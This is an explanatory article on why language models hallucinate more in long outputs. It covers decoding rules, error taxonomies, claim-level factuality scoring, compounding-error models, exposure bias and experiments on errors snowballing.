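# Hallucination in long language-model outputs: why errors grow with length, and how beam search and tree search are used against them

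## How a model writes a long answer and how its errors are counted

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt, such as answers to questions, summaries of documents and code. Some of the statements they produce are false or unsupported by the document the user supplied. Both kinds are called hallucinations. Long answers tend to contain more hallucinations than short ones, and they also stray more often from the user's instructions.

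Researchers have proposed several explanations for why errors grow with length. An early mistake may make later ones more likely, a long answer may use up the facts that the model reproduces most reliably, or the influence of a source or an instruction may fade as the text grows. Some remedies leave the model unchanged and alter how a program selects text from it. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel, and tree search explores possible continuations before choosing one. Judging these explanations and remedies requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and what an evaluator counts as an error.

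### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary usually contains roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A selection rule, separate from the network, then picks one token. The program appends it to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. Such models are called autoregressive because each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far, including any mistakes. Writing stops when the rule picks a special end marker.

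Let x stand for the prompt and y₁, y₂, and so on for the tokens of the answer y. The probability of the whole answer, its joint probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in its own context:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) applies it to the sentence "she went home". The first factor is the probability that the sentence starts with "she", the second is the probability that "went" follows "she", the third is the probability that "home" follows "she went", and the fourth is the probability that the sentence ends there. Without the fourth factor, the product would be the total probability of all texts that begin with those three words.

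An example with invented probabilities shows how much the selection rule matters. Suppose every sentence has three words, and the first is "she" with probability 0.6 or "they" with probability 0.4. After "she", the most likely word is "went" (0.5), and after "she went", it is "home" (0.4). After "they", "went" has probability 0.9, and after "they went", "home" also has probability 0.9. The joint probability of "she went home" is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, and that of "they went home" is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

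Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it starts with "she" and produces "she went home", which has little more than a third of the joint probability of "they went home". Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so over many runs it would write "they went home" about 32 times in a hundred and "she went home" 12 times. As Aboulalaâ points out, sampling token by token gives an exact draw from the joint distribution, even though each step uses only the probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding, however, is not guaranteed to find the sentence with the highest joint probability.

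Temperature controls how far sampling departs from the top choice. The program divides every score by a number τ before it applies softmax, so that a token v with score z(v) gets the probability exp(z(v)/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/τ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of only four words, any of which may follow "So long and thanks for":

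| Temperature τ | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text is generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling at temperature 1 has a different problem: there is a long tail of odd tokens, which are individually rare but together common enough to produce strange sentences. Chat systems therefore usually cut off the tail. Top-p sampling, which according to Aboulalaâ is the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

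None of these settings involves checking the text against facts. A high probability means a text is "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, and a false sentence with familiar wording can easily be more probable than a true one about an obscure subject.

### False, unsupported, or not what the user asked for

The vocabulary for these failures comes from research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them. The paper separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the article does not contain. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. Extrinsic hallucinations can therefore be true, but more than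 90% of those from the 2020 systems were false.

Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, they needed a second standard for judging the answers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's input or with the rest of the answer. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is a factuality hallucination. A summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa, when the supplied text has the Great Lakes region, contains a faithfulness hallucination.

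Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose reserving the word "hallucination" for conflicts with the input or with the training data. By their definition, a model trained on text up to September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the answer has been false since the Paris Games of 2024. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it conflicts with the document. The definition lets evaluators avoid settling what is true, but it requires knowing what the training data contained. Outsiders rarely know this, and Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether a statement is false about the world and whether the supplied source supports it.

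Breaking an instruction is a different error from making a false statement. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is true, so a fact-checker would pass it. An essay can also meet every requirement and still be full of factual errors. Huang and colleagues classify broken instructions as failures of faithfulness. *HAD* (2025), a more detailed taxonomy, does the same and splits the category into performing the wrong task and missing a requirement of format, length, subject or tone. Counting broken instructions together with false statements would hide whether a long answer had become less accurate or followed its instructions less closely, and the causes may differ.

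### Three meanings of "errors grow with length"

Longer answers may contain more errors in total, be more likely to contain at least one error, or have a larger share of claims (single checkable statements) that are wrong.

If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, independently of one another and of their position in the answer, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and has a 64% chance of containing at least one. With 100 claims, the average is five errors and the chance is above 99%. The longer answer is therefore a greater concern for someone who needs a document free of errors, even though its last claim is as reliable as its first. If instead the first 20 claims contained one error and the next 80 contained eight, the error rate would have doubled from 5% to 10%. Only a rise in the error rate shows that quality falls as the answer proceeds.

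Published figures often mix the three. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of three AI tools on questions about a set of documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, or 30%. The hallucinations came in clusters. A faulty response from Gemini contained four on average, one from NotebookLM three, and one from ChatGPT 1.5. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer answers, so the share of faulty answers is a poor guide to the share of faulty claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), on systems that retrieve legal texts before they answer, handles this better by counting the answers with no unsupported claims, with exactly one, with two, and so on. Isolated errors were more common there, but a system built on GPT-5 produced one answer with nine unsupported claims.

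The ranking of models can depend on the measure. In 2025 OpenAI reported several measures for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. Its o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong, slightly less than GPT-4o's 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The o3 responses also contained more correct claims, 7.7 on average compared with 6.8. Longer answers could explain this reversal, though the gaps are small and the per-response figure leaves out minor errors.

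Comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of length, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, found more partly wrong answers from Claude Opus, which wrote about 25 words per answer, than from GPT-5, which wrote about eight. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner design. It kept the model and topics the same, varied only the requested length, and found that the share of correct claims falls in longer answers.

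### Splitting an answer into claims and checking them

To measure an error rate per claim, an evaluator needs a list of claims. The standard procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which breaks each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag yields one claim about its chrysanthemum design, another about its white background and a third about its square shape. Min, Krishna and colleagues argued that a single verdict on a long answer is too coarse, since an answer with two thirds of its claims supported and one with a tenth supported would both count as wrong. Judging whole sentences is also too coarse, because 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in their study mixed supported and unsupported information.

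A checker then compares each claim with a source of knowledge. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, and FActScore is the average factual precision over the prompts that the model answered. The method assumes that the source settles each claim beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims count equally. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit the first two assumptions fairly well. The third is a simplification, since an invented criminal conviction lowers a biography's score no more than a wrong birth year does.

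Scores from 2023 are out of date. That year, human checkers found that 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. In 2025, OpenAI reported that on the FActScore test, gpt-5-thinking with web browsing got 1.0% of its claims wrong and o3 got 5.7% wrong. Web access and a different checking procedure rule out an exact comparison, but the error rate has clearly fallen a lot.

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about four dollars per biography, so they also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. Zhao and colleagues found two weaknesses in it. First, it uses only one page, so it marks a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is on another page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page does. Second, it checks claims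 out of context, and nobody can verify "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and then runs five Google searches per remaining claim by default. BAFE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, first checks claims against a Wikipedia page. It rewrites only the claims that fail this check and runs one Google search for each. BAFE has no relevance filter because SAFE's sometimes removed relevant claims. To compare the methods, three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

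| Method | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 min |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 min |
| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then Google Search | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 min |

The first row can be reconciled with the report by Min and colleagues that their estimator came within two percentage points of the human score. Their figure concerns averages over many biographies, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel, and their annotators judged claims against Wikipedia alone.

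The range of evidence matters when studying length, because a longer biography has to include more minor details, which are the most likely to be missing from the subject's own page. A check against that page alone could therefore show precision falling with length even if every added detail were true. BAFE reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. About one in nine of its verdicts still differs from the annotators', which is higher than the error rate of many recent models, so its scores are safer for comparing large sets of answers than for judging a single one.

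### Why precision alone rewards saying little

A model can reach high factual precision by writing very little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely correct but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the precision score.

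Error rates on attempted answers can be very misleading when models refuse questions at different rates. In a test of short factual questions by Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, was wrong in 26.84% of the answers it attempted, and GPT-4o in 45.15%. But Llama declined 56.77% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4.13%, so GPT-4o answered 52.59% of all questions correctly and Llama only 31.62%. Counting only correct answers encourages guessing, since a lucky guess earns a point and abstaining earns none. For that reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* counts correct answers, errors and abstentions separately.

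The paper that introduced SAFE also scores long answers on how many supported claims they contain. Recall@K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). With K at 64, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.16 and an F1 of 0.27. An answer with 80 claims, 72 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, full recall and an F1 of 0.95.

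The correction changes how models rank. When Bang and colleagues scored paragraph-length answers with K at 32, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65.24% and Qwen2.5-14B only 52.84%, yet Qwen had the higher F1, 60.11 to 58.54, because its answers contained more supported claims. The choice of K is a judgement about how much information a reader wants, and it varies between papers. *FactAlign* (2024) sets it at 100 and asks the model for as many details as possible. Recall@K measures only how many supported facts an answer contains, so an answer with enough correct trivia about Mary I would get full recall even if it left out her accession.

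F1@K also rises almost automatically as an answer grows towards K supported claims, and it can rise even while precision falls. An experiment that tests whether quality declines with length therefore has to report precision separately at each length.

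## The arithmetic of compounding errors and whether models obey it

A widely repeated argument holds that long outputs are bound to go wrong because small risks multiply. It comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2023) pictured all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the text out of the smaller tree. If e is the same at every token and the text can never return, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

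P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula works for larger steps, such as claims. If e is 1%, an answer has a 90% chance of containing no errors at 10 claims, 55% at 60 claims and 13% at 200. In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but held that it cannot remove the problem. At Harvard a year later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan an output by searching for one that meets an objective.

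If the error rate e is constant, factual precision (the share of claims that are correct) does not change with length. Compounding alone therefore cannot explain why Zhao and colleagues found lower factual precision in longer answers.

### How long an output can get

The formula also gives the length at which the chance of a flawless output drops to a chosen success rate s. Write p for the accuracy of a single step, so that p = 1 − e. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

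H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Length at a 90% success rate | Length at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this result to argue optimistically that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps but makes the reachable output ten times longer. For any fixed e above zero, the chance of a flawless output approaches zero as n grows, but real outputs have a finite length and the formula puts no lower limit on e.

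Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy is constant by giving models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, this would not have happened until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context.

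Those models answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning. "Thinking" models, which do write it out, completed far more steps. In 2025 GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If the formula held, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 3,000 steps to have a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps.

### Unequal steps

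*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Miranda notes that the algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about whether real systems meet these assumptions.

Tokens plainly don't all carry the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key tokens", such as those that state a fact or a logical connection, can ruin an answer. If k of the n tokens are key, and the two groups have different error rates, then

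P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

How fast reliability falls depends on how k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the first factor falls only as a power of n, and if k levels off, that factor stops falling. The second factor must also stay close to one. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on the non-key tokens, a text of 10,000 such tokens would have a 37% chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore assume that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates.

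Their evidence is weak. The central figure, that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key, comes from Fang and colleagues (2024), who compared how well a model predicts each token given a long or a short stretch of preceding text. That measures dependence on distant context, not the risk of error. In a biography, the subject's birth year may depend on nothing written earlier and still be the token most likely to be wrong. A fixed share of 9% would also make k proportional to n, so the decline would still be exponential, only slower.

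Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but this result concerns how much of its input a model needs and is little evidence about mistakes in its output. Another of their arguments rests on majority voting, in which a program samples several solutions and keeps the most common answer. Voting raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Contrary to their argument, this gain is compatible with uniform compounding, because independent errors would scatter the wrong answers over many different values, and voting works well in that situation. They acknowledge in their limitations section that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves are not fits to data.

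Unequal risk across steps does not by itself make long outputs safer. If each of 100 steps has a 1% risk of error, the chance that all are right is 37%. If ten steps have a 10% risk and the other ninety have none, the average risk is the same, but the chance that all are right falls to 35%. Long outputs are safer only if the risky steps become rarer or less risky as the text continues.

### Dependence between errors

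LeCun called the assumption of independence a strong one in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that by September 2025 the slide with the formula included the words "assuming independence of errors".

The independence assumption matters only under some definitions of e. By the chain rule, the probability of a flawless output is exactly the product of the probabilities that each step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. If e is the chance of a first error at each step, as in LeCun's picture of leaving the tree, e has to stay constant, but errors need not be independent. If e is instead the overall share of wrong steps, dependence can make a large difference. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong and the errors come in bursts of ten. Then one in ten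 100-step outputs contains a burst and 90% are flawless, compared with 37% under independence. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also ties the rate at which reliability falls to correlations between tokens in an output.

The most direct test of the exponential law comes from Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They chose tasks that repeat one simple operation N times and have a single correct answer:

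- replacing each letter of a string with the next one in a cyclic alphabet, so that with the alphabet A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB;
- adding two N-digit numbers;
- multiplying two strings of Pauli operators, which are matrices from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. Each position can be worked out alone, but the model also has to keep track of an overall factor of 1, −1, i or −i.

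Five models from 2025 did these tasks without calculators or code, usually on 100 problems at each length. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for short problems and then fell faster than an exponential curve allows. The exponential law fitted worse than the alternative on all 19 combinations of model and task, by wide margins. The alternative was

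accuracy(N) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the error rate at N = 1, and the average error rate per step is multiplied by α, the accumulation factor, each time the problem grows by one step. When α = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential law. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even an α of 1.01 multiplies the error rate by 2.7 over 100 steps.

Hou and colleagues summarise each curve by its crossover length, at which half of the answers are correct. Across all the curves it ranged from 7 to 344. For the letter task with a 13-letter alphabet, addition, and Pauli strings with the overall factor included, the crossovers were:

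| Model | Letters | Addition | Pauli strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

A model's error rate depends on the task. Grok 4 stayed accurate longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro when shifting letters but failed much sooner when adding numbers. Most of the models also did worse at shifting letters than at adding numbers, even though shifting letters involves no carrying.

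The data rule out a constant error rate, but they don't establish this particular formula. A different two-parameter curve fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases, though the competing curves gave crossover lengths within 15% of each other. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Scoring whole answers cannot establish this, because once one character is wrong, further errors don't change the score. The curves show that the risk of a first error, averaged over the steps, is higher in longer problems, which could have other causes. Longer inputs might make it harder for a model to keep track of its position from the start. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so a larger N lengthened the whole exchange, and an error in one problem could have affected the next. Hou and colleagues offer a model borrowed from the physics of magnets that produces a similar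 drop, but they present it as a description and leave the mechanism open.

The result has some practical use, because it means that splitting a task into parts can help. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply Pauli strings in two separate parts and then join the results, the crossover rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it reached 155. Under the exponential law, splitting a task in half would not improve accuracy, since the chance that both halves are right, pᴺᐟ² × pᴺᐟ², is still pᴺ. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less. Even when all its partial products were right, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three.

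### Recovering from an error

Miranda's alternative to the formula has two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each step a text on track goes off with probability e, and a text off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r at zero, the probability that the text is on track after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ again. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that probability levels off at 91%. It is still 91% after 200 steps, compared with 13% without recovery.

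The relevant figure depends on the output. A programmer who wants working code cares about the final version, so mistakes that the model has since repaired do no harm. A thinking model can likewise correct mistakes in its reasoning before it writes the answer. But a false birth year in a finished biography remains false however accurate the next paragraph is, so the chance of ending on track is the wrong measure for such texts.

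Miranda expects recovery to matter most when a program called a verifier checks each step for correctness and lets the model try again. The proof checker Lean can do this for mathematics. If a verifier caught every wrong step and allowed one independent retry, an error rate of 1% would drop to 0.01%, and the length at which an output has even odds of being error-free would rise from 69 steps to 6,931. Real verifiers make errors, and retries often repeat the same mistake. Miranda proposes fitting both models to measured success rates at different lengths but does not do so in the post.

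### Training on human text, generating from one's own

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. When it generates text, it continues from tokens it chose itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The concern is that one odd token creates a context unlike those in the training data, making further errors more likely.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, the study of how a program can copy an expert from recordings. A car that learns from a careful driver's recordings has no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so a small swerve can lead to a larger one. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply the theory to text, with human writing as the expert and each next token as an action. Let ε be the model's average error per step when it continues from human text. Its regret is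 the total error over T steps when it continues from its own text, less the expert's, which is zero by definition. The regret lies between two bounds:

Tε ≤ regret ≤ T²ε

The lower bound applies when errors have no after-effects, so each of the T steps adds ε to the expected number of errors. In the worst case, the model errs at every step after its first mistake, so a first mistake at step t leads to T − t + 1 errors in total. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all steps gives an upper bound of εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. With ε at 0.1%, a text of 100 steps contains 0.1 errors on average if errors have no after-effects, and about 5 in the worst case. At 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and about 19.

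The chance of a flawless text is the same with exposure bias as under LeCun's formula, because the two differ only in what happens after the first mistake. Exposure bias could therefore make the share of errors rise as texts get longer, which LeCun's formula cannot explain.

Arora and colleagues measure accumulation as the percentage by which regret exceeds its lower bound:

excess accumulated error = 100% × (regret − Tε) / (Tε)

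The experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued it to a length of up to 512 tokens. A second copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, served as the expert. Error was defined as how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged, so the study did not count false statements. The results depended on the rule for selecting tokens. One of the rules tested was top-k sampling, which draws from only the k most probable tokens.

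| Selection rule | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, five candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of error as nearly quadratic, but the error is still far below the worst case. An excess of 70% means 1.7 times the minimum, while the upper bound for 500 tokens is 500 times the minimum. Much of the excess also seems to reflect repetition. One greedy continuation repeatedly stated that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps a text from drifting into such loops.

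The study did show why perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss the problem, because it is calculated on human-written contexts. Perplexity tracked error per step on those contexts almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997) but was only loosely related to regret per step on the model's own text (0.40). Researchers already disagreed about whether exposure bias does much harm. A 2019 paper by He and colleagues found that language models recover from flawed contexts by themselves, but Arora and colleagues object that it relied on an informal definition of the bias. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which reduces the mismatch between training and generation, so figures from GPT-2 are a poor guide to current models that have had a lot of this training.

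### When the dependence on length disappears

Behaviour cloning means training a program to predict an expert's recorded actions, and basic language-model training is an instance of it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the regret of behaviour cloning need not grow with length. They consider the chance that the model disagrees with the expert anywhere in a text. If the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same token in the same context, then the model's text and the expert's text are identical up to the first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the model or the expert writes the text, and unfamiliar contexts add nothing to it.

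Suppose the score for a whole output lies between 0 and R. However many errors follow the first disagreement, they can cost at most R. After training on n complete texts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. The length of the text does not appear. This does not contradict the algebra of (1 − e)ⁿ, but it does mean that e need not be constant. If the chance of any disagreement in a whole text stays the same as texts get longer, the average chance per token has to fall. That is plausible because n counts texts, and longer texts supply more tokens to learn from.

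The result requires the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's token, and which language models normally use. It also matters how the output earns its score and whether the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. For a deterministic expert, the bound on regret grows with length as follows:

| Scoring | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
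|---|---|---|
| One bounded score for the whole output | No growth | Linear |
| A separate score for each step | Linear | Quadratic |

Human writers can continue a sentence in many acceptable ways, so the expert that a model imitates is random rather than deterministic. With one bounded score for the whole text, the bound still doesn't depend on length, but it shrinks more slowly as training texts are added. If every step earns its own score, the number of training texts required can grow with the square of the length.

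The guarantee also requires the set of candidate models to contain the expert, a condition that is harder to meet because no network reproduces human writing exactly. Foster and colleagues show that the consequences depend on how the mismatch is measured. If the best candidate is close to the expert's distribution over whole texts, by a strict measure, the guarantee still does not depend on length. If it only has a small error rate per step, the guarantee for a simpler form of behaviour cloning again worsens in proportion to length, and this cannot be improved in general.

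In experiments by Foster and colleagues, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps made little difference for a simulated walking robot and even improved imitation of an Atari player. But regret rose with length in the test closest to language, where a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned from another how to close round, square and curly brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert, and an indirect measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. Long factual answers probably resemble the bracket task more than the walking robot, because a longer biography requires facts that a shorter one can leave out.

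## Errors that make later errors likelier

In theory, exposure bias could make every token after a first mistake wrong, or it could do no harm. Where real models fall between these extremes depends on how an error affects the text after it. Researchers call it self-conditioning when errors in the context make a model more likely to make further errors. When the errors are false statements, they also call it snowballing.

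Ordinary text generation is enough for one error to lead to another. Suppose a user asks whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but the selection rule picks "No" as the first token, which then stays in the context. In training text, an explanation nearly always supports the answer before it, so the most likely continuation is a claim that 9677 is the product of two smaller numbers. No such numbers exist, so any factors the model gives will be wrong, and later statements may build on that false claim.

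### Justifying a wrong answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and gave an example in which GPT-4 wrote that 9677 equals 13 × 745, though the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and the number always was. In the second, it had to say whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, it was given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. To justify a wrong answer, the model would need a specific piece of false evidence, such as a factor,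 a senator or a flight. The researchers extracted this evidence and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to settle hard questions of the prime and flight kind in one step. Even so, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's answers and 98% of ChatGPT's. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat in the conference version of the paper and repeated the test on newer versions of the OpenAI models:

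| Model | Wrong answers | False evidence identified when shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT), 2023 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

Most of the false evidence therefore did not come from missing knowledge. However, the correct verdict on a proposed factor was always "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well on the recognition test. The questions also made a second error almost unavoidable, since only false evidence can support a wrong answer. In a biography, a wrong birth year doesn't force the model to get the person's occupation wrong. The experiment shows how firmly these models kept to a first answer, but not how often one error leads to another in ordinary prose.

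Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question delayed the commitment and cut the share of wrong answers to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. The benefit disappeared when Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one. Both models were then wrong more than half the time, and over 65% of those wrong answers contained evidence that the model could identify as false. Raising the temperature didn't help. Beam search with ten candidates, which the researchers could try only on LLaMA, reduced errors about primes but increased errors about senators, and the average error rate stayed at 67%.

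Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly responsible. Writers correct their drafts before publishing them, so published text rarely shows an author making a mistake and then taking it back. A model trained on such text learns to treat the preceding text as correct.

### Planted errors in a running sum

A stricter test changes the number of earlier errors and keeps everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-sum task, in which accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy falls even when the history has no errors, length is causing the fall. If it falls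 further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are also lowering accuracy.

Once a running total is wrong, later totals inherit the error. Sinha and colleagues didn't count these inherited errors as new ones. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

Both causes contributed. With an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models declined less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), stayed almost perfect. Self-conditioning still affected these large models. Their accuracy fell when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

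Sinha and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a history of wrong totals works like examples of giving wrong totals. Larger models are better at continuing a pattern, good or bad.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to previous answers.

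Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps, without special training, still did worse after a history with planted errors. Instructions to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. The same instructions barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which often made mistakes in the checks. Showing the model only the most recent turns did help. This works for a running sum, which requires only the latest total, but a model writing a long report needs to see the beginning to stay consistent with it.

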